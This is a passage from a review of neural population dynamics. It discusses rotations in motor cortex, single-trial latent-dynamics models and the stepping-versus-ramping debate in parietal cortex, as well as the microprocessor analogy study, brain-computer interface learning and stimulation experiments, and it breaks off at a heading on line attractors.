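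They conclude that rotations indicate only a wave of activity and reveal nothing about the system that generates it. This is right for rotations taken alone. A chain of neurons that excite each other would produce the wave, and so would a shared input that reaches the neurons with different delays. Lebedev and colleagues note that jPCA could find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, which cannot influence one another. Averages over trials cannot distinguish these cases, because they discard the fluctuations that connected neurons would share on a single trial.

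### Where the rotation comes from

Even if the rotations reflect a dynamical system, that system could extend well beyond motor cortex. *Self-configuring feedback loops for sensorimotor control* notes that an earlier network model reproduced the rotations without sensory feedback. Many researchers took such results as evidence that connections within motor cortex generate the rotations. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) tested whether those connections are necessary.

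The researchers trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. Each network had two layers of 500 units and received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds. In a reaching task, the network moved the hand to a target. In a posture task, it returned the hand to its place after a sudden push. They also trained networks without recurrent connections, so that units in the same layer could not influence each other. Any change in these networks' activity over time had to come from their inputs.

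They also analysed recordings from monkeys performing the posture task. The table gives the fit of jPCA's skew-symmetric matrix and of an unconstrained matrix, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Signal | Task | Rotation only (R²) | Unconstrained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with recurrent connections | Reaching | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Network without recurrent connections | Reaching | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Network with recurrent connections | Posture | 0.55 | 0.83 |
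| Network without recurrent connections | Posture | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Monkey motor cortex | Posture | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | Posture | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Monkey joint angles and velocities | Posture | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Monkey muscles | Posture | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.07 to 0.19 |

The networks without recurrent connections still rotated, and their rotation was significantly stronger than in surrogate data generated with tensor maximum entropy. The rotation probably came from the arm's movement. When a push moves a joint, its velocity peaks before its angle does, so plotting one against the other gives a loop. The activity of units that receive both signals therefore rotates too. In the monkeys, rotation was at least as strong in somatosensory and parietal cortex, which process signals from the body, as in motor cortex.

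These results show that a rotation in motor cortex need not come from connections within it, but they don't establish that feedback produces it in a real animal. For the networks without recurrent connections, the evidence for linear dynamics is mixed, because the unconstrained fits were no better than fits to the surrogates. Kalidindi and colleagues also found that in the recurrent network, sensory input contributed about twice as much as recurrent input to the units' activity, but they caution against applying this ratio to the brain.

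Timing limits how much feedback can explain in reaching. Churchland and colleagues point out that the hand has not yet moved during roughly the first 150 milliseconds of the changing activity. Kalidindi and colleagues accept that feedback from the movement cannot produce this early activity, and they estimate that signals from the limb take about 20 milliseconds to reach cortex. Feedback could therefore have affected only about the last 30 milliseconds of the 200-millisecond window in the 2012 study. Feedback explains the posture task much better, since that task begins with a push on the arm.

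Other brain areas could still supply the early pattern. In *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations*, a commentary on these results, Sani and Shanechi (2021) describe it as an open question whether the activity is generated within motor cortex or driven by ongoing input from other regions. They cite a 2020 review by Vyas and colleagues, whose framework, computation through population dynamics, allows for both. A rule such as dr/dt = f(r) + u can describe motor cortex even if much of the activity depends on the input u. Finding out how much does requires experiments that change the inputs, such as those on the motor thalamus, which sends signals to motor cortex.

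The rotation also depends on the behaviour. When Kalidindi and colleagues trained a network to follow a target moving at constant speed, so that the arm no longer started and ended at rest, the rotation-only fit fell to 0.13. This was still significantly better than the fit for the surrogates, so a significant result can accompany a weak rotation. Standard reaching tasks may favour rotations because the hand has to speed up and then stop.

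Suresh and colleagues (2020) found that rotations were largely absent from the hand area of motor cortex when monkeys grasped objects without reaching. Rotations appear when monkeys reach and grasp together, possibly because of the reach. Kalidindi and colleagues attribute the difference to sensory input that drives grasping activity in less regular ways, while Kuzmina and colleagues suggest that the order of firing varies more between grasps than between reaches. The result counts against the idea that motor cortex generally produces movement through rotations. It also shows that jPCA does not find strong rotations in every recording of smooth activity.

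The absence of a rotation can also depend on the analysis. In the same grasping data, Kuzmina and colleagues found that widening the spike smoothing from 10 to 20 milliseconds could determine whether activity in somatosensory cortex appeared to rotate.

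## Fitting latent dynamics to single trials

jPCA, the method behind the rotations in motor cortex, starts from firing rates averaged over many trials. An average can show a pattern that occurred on none of the trials. This is a particular problem in research on decisions, because an animal takes a different amount of time to decide on each trial. Models of latent dynamics try to recover the path of activity on single trials, but the path they return depends partly on what they assume about it.

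### Steps that average to a ramp

Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second until the animal decides, then at 40. On four trials, the rate jumps at 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds.

| Time of jump | 0–100 ms | 100–200 ms | 200–300 ms | 300–400 ms | 400–500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 ms | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 300 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
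| 400 ms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Average** | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |

The average climbs steadily, although the neuron never fired at 25, 30 or 35 spikes per second. With more trials and evenly spread jumps, the average becomes a straight line. Its slope can even appear to follow the strength of the evidence. If weaker evidence makes the neuron drop to 8 spikes per second on a quarter of the trials, the average ends at 32 instead of 40, so the ramp is shallower. Averaging can also hide structure. A rhythm that starts at a random point in its cycle on each trial averages to a flat line.

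Looking at one trial at a time does not solve the problem, because spikes are too sparse. A neuron firing at a steady 20 spikes per second produces an average of two spikes in a 100-millisecond window. If its spikes follow a Poisson process, about one window in seven contains four or more, and four is the average for a neuron firing at 40 spikes per second. Researchers therefore need a model to combine evidence across neurons, trials or both.

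### What each family of models builds in

The models treat spikes as noisy observations of a few hidden variables, x(t), which take a different path on each trial. All trials share the same parameters, such as how strongly each neuron's firing depends on each variable.

Gaussian-process factor analysis (GPFA) assumes that the hidden variables are smooth. It models each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of them plus private noise, and it assumes that the values of a hidden variable at two moments u apart have a correlation of

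exp(−u²/2τ²)

GPFA learns the timescale τ from the data. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the correlation is 0.61 between moments 100 milliseconds apart and 0.14 between moments 200 milliseconds apart. GPFA has no rule for how activity at one moment produces activity at the next. It also tends to turn a sudden jump into a gradual rise, so a smooth path from GPFA is not evidence against jumps.

Latent factor analysis via dynamical systems (LFADS) assumes that a recurrent neural network generates the activity. One network takes the spikes from a trial and estimates a starting state. A second network, the generator, runs forward from that state, and weighted sums of its units determine the neurons' firing rates. Bayones and colleagues list LFADS among the methods that recover differences between trials that averaging removes. A generator can produce jumps, ramps or rotations. The analyst can also let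 the first network estimate inputs to the generator during the trial. A sudden change could then come from an input or from the generator's own dynamics, and both explanations may fit the data equally well.

Switching linear dynamical systems assume that activity moves between a few regimes, each with a simple rule:

x(t + 1) = A_z x(t) + b_z + noise

Here z is the current regime, with its own matrix A_z and offset b_z. In the traditional version, switches do not depend on x. *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) lets the probability of a switch depend on x, so the model can also learn which conditions each regime applies in. For example, one regime might accumulate evidence, and another might hold the result once x passes a threshold. But the method will also divide a smoothly curved flow into regimes, so finding regimes is not evidence that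 the brain has them. The boundaries between regimes can also produce spurious oscillations in the fitted dynamics. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) addresses this problem by blending neighbouring regimes smoothly.

### Stepping or ramping in parietal cortex

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of a monkey's parietal cortex contains neurons that fire before eye movements to a particular place. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving and reports its choice by looking at one of two targets, the average firing rate of these neurons ramps up or down. The standard explanation is drift-diffusion, in which a decision variable accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a bound:

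Δx = μΔt + σ√Δt × ε

The drift μ depends on the strength and direction of the motion, σ sets the size of the noise, and ε is a random number from a bell curve.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) tested a ramping model against a stepping model in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*. They chose 40 LIP neurons whose firing distinguished strongly between the two choices and ramped when averaged across trials. They fitted both models to each neuron's spikes without using the monkey's choices. In the ramping model, the firing rate followed a drift-diffusion process and stopped at an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate started at a neutral level and jumped once, at a random time, to a high or low level.

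Stepping scored better than ramping for 31 of the 40 neurons on the deviance information criterion (DIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. Among neurons with a DIC difference of more than 10, commonly regarded as strong evidence, stepping did better for 25 and ramping for 6. Both models reproduced the average firing rates fairly well (R² of 0.94 for stepping and 0.78 for ramping), but only stepping came close to reproducing the variance across trials. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the number of spikes did.

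Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials by their inferred step times, and the average showed a sharp jump between two flat stretches. They acknowledged that this result could not rule out ramping. An algorithm that searches each trial for its best step will find some sudden change even in a random walk, and aligning the trials by those changes will make the change in the average look sharper.

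Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the comparison was unfair to the ramping model, which always started at the same time, while the stepping model could jump at any time. The dots moved for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but Shadlen and colleagues estimated from the monkey's accuracy that it used only about 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion. The monkey could therefore have started accumulating evidence at a different time on each trial.

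They also cited other experiments. When monkeys could respond as soon as they were ready, LIP activity before slow responses did not stay neutral until the end, as it would have if each neuron stepped when the decision finished. When the evidence was a sequence of shapes, activity rose or fell a little with each shape. Later shapes had no less effect than earlier ones, although they should have had less if each neuron stepped only once, because more neurons would already have stepped. This is stronger evidence against one-time steps than the objection about start times, but it comes from a different task, and LIP might behave differently there.

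In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"*, Latimer and colleagues replied that the critics were attacking extrapolations they had not made in the original report. This is a fair defence of the narrow claim that stepping fitted these spikes better than one ramping model. But the finding was interesting because it seemed to describe activity in LIP, and that depends on whether the ramping model was a reasonable version of drift-diffusion.

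### A missing baseline

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found a more specific fault in the ramping model, which had an upper bound but no lower one. On trials with strong evidence against a neuron's target, the predicted firing rate therefore fell almost to zero, whereas real LIP neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second. The stepping model could match this plateau by setting its low firing rate to 10 spikes per second.

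The penalty for late spikes is severe. Suppose a neuron fires five spikes in the last half second of a trial. A model that predicts 10 spikes per second gives those spikes a log-likelihood about 18 higher than a model that predicts 0.1. The DIC is based on −2 times the log-likelihood, so this one trial could shift it by about 36, well past the threshold for strong evidence. A shallower drift reduces the penalty, but then the model misses the early fall in firing.

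Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the bias using Latimer and colleagues' own code. They simulated neurons that followed the ramping model, and the comparison identified ramping in all but one data set. They then added 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, and the comparison strongly favoured stepping. The original validation did not reveal the problem because its simulated neurons also fell almost silent.

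The real neurons fitted this explanation. Nine of the 40 had an inferred low level below 2 spikes per second, and the comparison selected ramping for five of them, but for only four of the other 31. Zylberberg and Shadlen also lowered the baseline of 16 neurons from an experiment in which monkeys responded when ready, by removing spikes at random. This raised the number classified as ramping from four to eight. The result is good evidence that the comparison was biased, but not that LIP neurons follow drift-diffusion, since they changed the spikes rather than correcting the model.

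The fault reflects a general weakness in ranking models. Every model of a brain area is incomplete, and a small mismatch with the data can affect its score more than the idea it represents does. If spikes are more or less regular than a model assumes, if a neuron carries a second signal, or if its firing drifts during a session, data generated under one theory can look more like data from the other.

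Zoltowski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, first allowed non-Poisson spiking in both the stepping and ramping models, and stepping still described more neurons. When they then gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a curved relationship between the hidden variable and the firing rate, it accounted for about as many neurons as stepping did.

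So whether stepping fit most neurons better depended on which version of the ramping model it was compared with, and even the better version was not a clear winner. For many neurons, the fitted ramp also had very large random fluctuations. A path that fluctuates enough can cross from a low rate to a high one almost at once, which makes it hard to distinguish from a step. Recordings of single neurons may therefore not be enough to settle whether firing rates step or ramp.

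### Hundreds of neurons on the same trial

Recording many neurons at once gives more evidence about each trial. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that this was difficult in LIP because neurons that respond to the same place are not grouped together. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) used new high-density probes to record 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time, in eight sessions with two monkeys that responded as soon as they were ready.

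The researchers reduced each population to a single signal in several ways. One method used regression to find the weighted sum that best matched a ramp, another took the first principal component, and a third averaged the neurons whose preferred place overlapped one of the targets. The regression might have produced ramps because it was fit to them, but the other methods gave similar results. On single trials, the signals wandered. Their variance grew with time, and their values at different times had roughly the correlations expected from diffusion, after an adjustment for variance from other sources.

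Higher values of the signal before 550 milliseconds also predicted more choices of the corresponding target and faster responses, even though the analysis included only responses after 670 milliseconds. Earlier values predicted much less once the researchers accounted for the value at 550 milliseconds, as expected if each value contains the evidence accumulated so far. Steinemann and colleagues concluded that the ramps in averaged data come from drift-diffusion on single trials. In their commentary *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) agreed that the recordings are further evidence for drift-diffusion.

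The tests of variance and correlation are weaker evidence for diffusion than they appear, because a stepping signal can also pass them. In diffusion without drift, the variance grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between the values at times s and t, where s < t, is √(s/t). The same is true of a signal that starts at 0 and makes a single jump to +1 or −1, if both directions and all jump times are equally likely. Its variance is the probability that it has already jumped, which grows in proportion to time. Its covariance at two times is the probability that it jumped before the earlier one, which again gives a correlation of √(s/t). For example, both models predict a correlation of 0.5 between the values at 100 and 400 milliseconds. A more decisive test would be to examine the full distribution of values at one moment, which should have three clusters for stepping but one broad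 hump for diffusion. The wandering traces favour diffusion, though noise from a limited number of neurons can also make a trace wander.

A wandering population signal also does not show whether each neuron ramps or steps. Latimer and colleagues had already noted that a population could ramp on a single trial if its neurons stepped at different times, and *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* explores a circuit model of this kind. But the steps could not be independent. Halfway through the earlier example, when each neuron is equally likely to fire at 20 or 40 spikes per second, the average of 100 independent neurons would vary by only about 1 spike per second between trials. Fluctuations that predict the monkey's response must be shared across neurons, so something graded would have to coordinate the steps.

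The single decision signal may also partly reflect the task, in which the monkey uses one eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to make these two reports separately and described distinct but coordinated representations in LIP.

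### A wider set of candidates

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, did not restrict the comparison to two models. They studied two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares and then reached for a target. Their model has one hidden variable that follows

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

where ξ is random noise and D sets its strength. Φ is a landscape, and x tends to move downhill like a ball with random pushes. A straight slope would correspond to ramping. A dip with a barrier on each side would correspond to stepping, because x would stay in the dip until noise pushed it out. The researchers learned the shape of Φ from the spikes. They also learned a separate tuning curve for each neuron, which could rise and then fall as x increased.

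The landscape sloped almost evenly down to the correct choice, with a single barrier on the way to the wrong one, and so matched neither of the expected shapes. The researchers found the same shape when they fitted the model to spikes from a simulated network with two competing groups of neurons, in which activity settles into one of two stable states. They therefore interpret the barrier as evidence for an attractor mechanism. An attractor is a state to which activity returns after a small disturbance.

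Individual neurons had very different average responses but similar landscapes. To test whether they also followed the same path on each trial, the researchers inferred x from all but one of the neurons and used it to predict the remaining neuron's spikes. In monkey T, these predictions were clearly better than those based on the neuron's own average response. In monkey O, the advantage was small and not statistically significant. The model also predicted the monkeys' choices, with a median accuracy of 90 per cent for monkey T and 73 per cent for monkey O. It did so more accurately than a decoder trained on the choices, although the model was fitted without them.

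This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two fixed models, because the method could have returned a slope or a pair of barriers. Genkin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mixture of stepping and ramping neurons because their models required every neuron's rate to rise or fall steadily with the hidden variable. However, the new model still assumes a single hidden variable, and the population fits converged in only 24 of 30 sessions. The results also come from premotor cortex during a task with a still image, so they do not establish what LIP neurons do while a monkey watches moving dots.

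### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Predicting spikes well, even those of neurons left out of the fit, does not show that a model has the right mechanism. Suppose ten unrecorded neurons form a chain, and a pulse of activity passes from each to the next in one time step. Every neuron in the chain also excites one recorded neuron, which has no memory of its own. The recorded neuron stays active for ten steps. A researcher who sees only this neuron might fit the model

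x(t + 1) = a x(t)

If the recording ends before the pulse leaves the chain, the best value of a is exactly 1. The model then predicts new trials perfectly, including those with a weaker or stronger pulse. But with a = 1, the model would hold any level of activity forever, so it has a line attractor, a continuous range of states in which activity can stay. The real circuit has no such attractor, and its activity stops when the pulse leaves the chain. Testing the model on held-out neurons wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a second neuron driven by the same chain would be easy to predict from the first.

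Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) showed in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* that this can happen when researchers train recurrent networks to reproduce recordings. They simulated circuits with known connections and trained other networks on the activity of only some of the neurons. When the original circuit passed activity forward much like the chain, or had connections with a simple low-dimensional structure, the trained network could have attractors that the original lacked. The problem is likely to be common, because even recordings of tens of thousands of neurons cover a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits.

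Sparse recordings can also lead to errors even when the researcher knows the right equations. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* calculates that an idealised reconstruction of a circuit's latent dynamics is correct on average, but that any single reconstruction can be far off if it uses very few of the neurons. Recording more neurons reduces this error, but it would help with the chain only if the recording included the chain's own neurons.

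Information about wiring can rule out some wrong mechanisms. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons depended on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and relied on spurious connections within the second group. When the researchers pushed its activity to an extreme and let it relax, the model oscillated, unlike the true circuit. Another model was given a list of which connections between the groups existed, but not their strengths. It recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and relaxed almost exactly as the circuit did.

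*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) trained models on the current and voltage of a simulated neuron governed by the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic account of how a cell produces a spike. It concludes that recovering the hidden states does not guarantee that a model has learned the mechanism.

### Checks before trusting a fitted model

Before comparing models on a recording, researchers can simulate data from each model and count how often the comparison picks the model that generated the data. The simulations need to include the complications of the real recording, such as baseline firing and variable start times, because Latimer and colleagues' comparison passed a test that left them out. If the comparison often picks the wrong model, researchers cannot use it to choose between the models for that recording, however large the difference in scores.

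Predicting held-out neurons tests whether a model has found activity that the population shares, because a flexible model can fit each neuron's quirks without finding any. *Neural Latents Benchmark '21* (2021), a public competition for latent variable models, uses such predictions as its main score. The score measures how well a model captures shared activity, so two models with different mechanisms can score equally well.

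A ranking also doesn't show whether the best model is adequate. To check this, Genkin and colleagues compared the variation in spike timing that their model left unexplained with a separate estimate of the randomness of each neuron's spiking. The two agreed closely across neurons, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.73 in the two monkeys, so a better model of the firing rates could explain little more.

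Comparing more models reduces the risk of selecting the better of two poor ones, but a very flexible model can add barriers or attractors that fit noise. Fitting it separately to two halves of the trials shows which features recur. This check would miss the false attractor in the chain example, because both halves would give a = 1. An experimenter could expose it by activating the recorded neuron directly, because the neuron's activity would vanish at the next step instead of persisting.

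## Testing components on known systems and by perturbation

Most of the evidence so far comes from recordings of unperturbed activity in brains that nobody fully understands. Researchers can go further by running a decomposition method on a machine they already understand and comparing the result with how the machine actually works. They can also perturb brain activity.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

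*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, so the simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. The paper treats three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow to play them, so the researchers studied the chip as it started each game.

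Engineers know how the chip is organized, but none of the methods recovered that hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in a few registers. The arithmetic unit that combines them contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" | There is only one physical type |
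| Remove one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games | Each transistor helps with simple operations that are not specific to a game |
| Plot tuning curves | Some transistors switched on more often for certain pixel brightnesses | The five examples shown had no direct link to brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
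| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator on the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Components that matched the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

The lesions left at most 385 transistors that some games needed and others did not. Suppose one of these carries a digit when a sum is too large for one byte, and only Donkey Kong needs such a sum while starting. Removing the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, but it would still be wrong to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", because its function is to carry a digit.

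Non-negative matrix factorisation fits the equation X = AS + E with no negative numbers in A or S. Jonas and Kording used it to extract six components from the activity of a chip running Space Invaders, then compared them with 25 known signals inside the chip. One component followed the clock, another a clock signal half a cycle out of step, and a third the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

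These components were real, unlike the phantom waves that PCA finds in smooth data. Someone could have correctly inferred from them that the chip has a clock, but would have learned nothing about registers, addition or the games. In a brain, too, the most prominent components could reflect routine processes that every task requires. On the chip, a match between a component and a variable explained very little, yet Jonas and Kording point out that neuroscientists often treat such a match as a sign that the variable is important to the brain.

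One objection is that chips differ from brains, whose neurons are noisy and slow, work in parallel, and have far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept this, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of part and no noise, and there is a complete record of its activity.

The reply is convincing about noise and the amount of data, but less so about organisation. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every program, so a search for parts devoted to one behaviour will almost certainly fail. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. They also concede that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, which is closer to what a well-designed animal experiment aims for. The study is therefore weak evidence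 that these methods fail on brains, but good evidence that a component can match a real signal without explaining the computation, since one clear example is enough to show that.

Trained neural networks are a closer substitute for a brain, and researchers can inspect them just as completely. In Langdon and Engel's networks, for example, a decoder found a motion signal that barely affected the choice.

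### Learning inside and outside the manifold

No one has a complete description of how motor cortex works to check a component against, but experimenters can change the effect of its activity. In a brain-computer interface, electrodes record neurons, and a formula called a mapping converts their activity into the movement of a cursor. The experimenters write the mapping, so they know exactly which patterns of activity will move the cursor as required. They can reward an animal for producing patterns that it does not normally produce.

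Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, studied two rhesus macaques. Each monkey moved a cursor to one of eight targets using the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex. A unit was all the spikes detected on one electrode. In a calibration at the start of each day, the researchers applied factor analysis to the activity and kept ten dimensions, which they called the intrinsic manifold. They also fitted a mapping from neural activity to cursor movement that the monkey found easy to use. Later in the session, they replaced it with a new mapping for 600 trials (monkey J) or 400 trials (monkey L).

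The new mapping was either a within-manifold or an outside-manifold change. In the three-neuron example from the start, neuron 2 always fires at the average of neurons 1 and 3. Suppose the cursor's speed at first depends on the difference between neurons 1 and 3. A within-manifold change could make it depend on the average of all three neurons instead. The monkey can already vary that average, so it only has to learn a new use for a familiar pattern. An outside-manifold change could make the speed depend on how far neuron 2 departs from the average of the other two. That quantity is always zero in the monkey's usual activity, so the monkey would have to produce a new pattern to move the cursor.

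The real changes were less extreme. The new mappings were roughly 40 to 80 degrees from the old ones, so some of the monkey's usual activity still moved the cursor.

The researchers measured learning on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (full recovery of performance with the original mapping). Monkey J learned much better in 28 within-manifold sessions than in 39 outside-manifold sessions (P < 10⁻⁶), and monkey L showed the same difference across 14 within-manifold and 15 outside-manifold sessions (P < 10⁻³). After within-manifold sessions, the monkeys were briefly worse at using the original mapping when it returned, as people are when they take off distorting glasses. They showed no such decline after outside-manifold sessions, which suggests that they had learned little or nothing in those sessions.

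To control for other reasons an outside-manifold mapping might have been harder, Sadtler and colleagues made sure that both kinds of change hurt performance equally at first, were equally far from the original mapping, and required similar changes in the tuning of individual units. For monkey L, they also matched the number of possible solutions. The monkeys' hands hardly moved in either case.

It is important to control for initial performance. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), a simulated network performed a similar task, then received a new decoder while its connections stayed the same. Decoder changes outside the manifold caused larger errors than changes within it, whether or not the network's dynamics were constrained. A larger error immediately after the change is therefore not evidence of a constraint, though slower recovery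 from an equal error is.

These results make it less likely that activity stays in a few dimensions only because simple tasks require no more. This task required more and rewarded it, and the monkeys still struggled. Factor analysis, fitted only to an earlier recording, also predicted which mappings the monkeys would learn. A summary unrelated to the circuit would have been unlikely to do so.

The experiment supports the subspace, but not any particular axes within it. It also does not establish that the subspace has ten dimensions. The best estimate ranged from 4 to 16 across days, and Sadtler and colleagues decline to give a true dimensionality for motor cortex.

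The experiment also doesn't show where the constraint lies. A monkey whose cursor drifts left can compensate by aiming right, reusing activity it already produces. This strategy works for many within-manifold changes but cannot create a new pattern. Bayones and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Golub and colleagues, which found that learning can work much like this, with existing patterns assigned to new movements. The monkeys may therefore have reached the limit of a quick strategy, and motor cortex might have produced other patterns given different inputs.

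The constraint is also temporary. Sadtler and colleagues suggested that outside-manifold learning might need several days of practice. According to Bayones and colleagues, Oby and colleagues showed in 2019 that monkeys can generate new patterns with longer training. The manifold is better understood as a guide to what an animal can do within hours than as a fixed boundary.

### Running a sequence backwards

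A neural population might be able to reach every point in its manifold but not take every route between them. Oby and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking monkeys to change the order in which their activity patterns occurred. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025), the monkeys saw their own neural activity in real time as a moving cursor, which they had to guide along its natural path, backwards or sideways. Even after extended practice, they could not readily depart from the natural path. Pecchia, in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*, a Carnegie Mellon account of the work, adds that visual feedback and rewards did not help, and that the result applies to a timescale of one to two hours.

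Reversal is a particularly informative request, because the reversed path passes through the same states as the original. The monkeys' difficulty therefore cannot be that the individual patterns were unfamiliar. Suppose that activity follows

dx/dt = Mx + u

where u is the input and is close to zero on the natural path. To travel backwards, the activity needs a velocity of −Mx at every state. The input would have to be

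u = −2Mx

so it must first cancel the circuit's own push and then supply an equal push the other way. If the circuit had no dynamics of its own and simply followed its inputs, reversing the path would require only the same inputs in the opposite order.

The result also makes it less likely that a curved path reflects only the smoothness of the data. A smooth path is equally smooth in reverse, so smoothness alone can't explain why one direction would be harder to produce. But the experiment does not settle the dispute over rotations in motor cortex, because a chain of neurons that fire in a fixed order would also be hard to reverse. So would a fixed sequence of inputs from another area, if the monkey could not rearrange it.

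*Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025), an independent commentary, concludes that the time course of activity cannot change rapidly and may both reflect and constrain the brain's computations. This reading is more careful than the Pittsburgh account's comparison with a roller coaster, because practice over days might change the time course, as it changed the manifold.

In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) found more flexibility in two people paralysed by spinal injuries. Each moved a cursor by attempting to use a game controller. The researchers made the cursor either responsive or sluggish. The two participants took an average of 0.43 and 0.79 seconds to reach a target with the responsive cursor, and 1.91 and 2.07 seconds with the sluggish one.

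Fast and slow movements in the same direction began from similar states of motor cortex. They should have begun from different states if motor cortex ran by itself once a movement began. The population's activity changed quickly at first, then its rate of change fell by about 92 per cent and stayed low while the participant kept the cursor moving. Activity in this steady phase still indicated the target, so the participants were not idle. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the distance to the target instead of the cursor's responsiveness, and when the responsiveness changed unpredictably between trials. They attribute the differences between fast and slow movements to continuing input from outside motor cortex, although they acknowledge that their models do not rule out every self-contained nonlinear system.

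Yin and colleagues also suggest that there are no constraints on the paths between points in the manifold. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they never asked the participants to reverse a path or bend it sideways. Holding activity near one state requires an input that balances the circuit's push at that state, while reversing a whole path requires a changing input that overcomes the push everywhere along it. The same kind of circuit could therefore make it easy for people to hold a state and nearly impossible for monkeys to reverse a path.

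### Stimulating motor cortex

In a brain-computer interface experiment, the animal has to produce the unusual activity itself. If it fails, it may be unable to produce that activity or may not have discovered how. Stimulation removes this ambiguity because the experimenter changes the activity directly.

In *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) stimulated the motor cortex of macaques during reaching and recorded from the surrounding neurons. They used small electric currents and optogenetics, in which light activates neurons carrying a light-sensitive protein. They then related the activity to models of interacting excitatory and inhibitory neurons to identify the subspace in which the dynamics of reaching take place. According to Duncker's summary of the main result for a seminar at the Sainsbury Wellcome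 Centre, stimulation disturbed behaviour only to the extent that it changed activity within this subspace.

This comes close to the ideal test of a component, which compares pushes along it with equally strong pushes in other directions. It supports the claim that the system uses the subspace. It also shows that a large change in firing can have little effect if it lies in the wrong directions, so the size of a signal is a poor guide to its importance. Such a test is most convincing when analysts define the subspace from undisturbed reaches, because searching many directions afterwards could always find some that fit.

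O'Shea and colleagues also concluded that the subspace is oriented so that it avoids strong amplification by the cortical circuit. Amplification can occur even in a stable circuit. Take two patterns whose strengths follow

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

A push of size 1 along either pattern eventually fades, but a push along the second drives activity along the first up to 3.7 before fading. If movement depended on the first pattern, a small disturbance in the second could ruin a reach. A circuit is more robust if disturbances in other patterns are not amplified into the ones it uses for movement.

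Current and light did not have the same effect on the cortex. In the conference abstract *Electrical but not optogenetic stimulation drives nonlinear contraction of neural states* (2022), the same group reported that electrical stimulation drew different states of the population closer together, while light did not. An input that is merely added to the activity leaves the difference between two states unchanged at that moment, because

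(x₁ + p) − (x₂ + p) = x₁ − x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are two states of the whole population, and p is the push. Contraction means the current did more than add p. Part of a stimulation effect can therefore come from the stimulation tool, just as part of a component can come from the analysis method.

### Testing a line attractor

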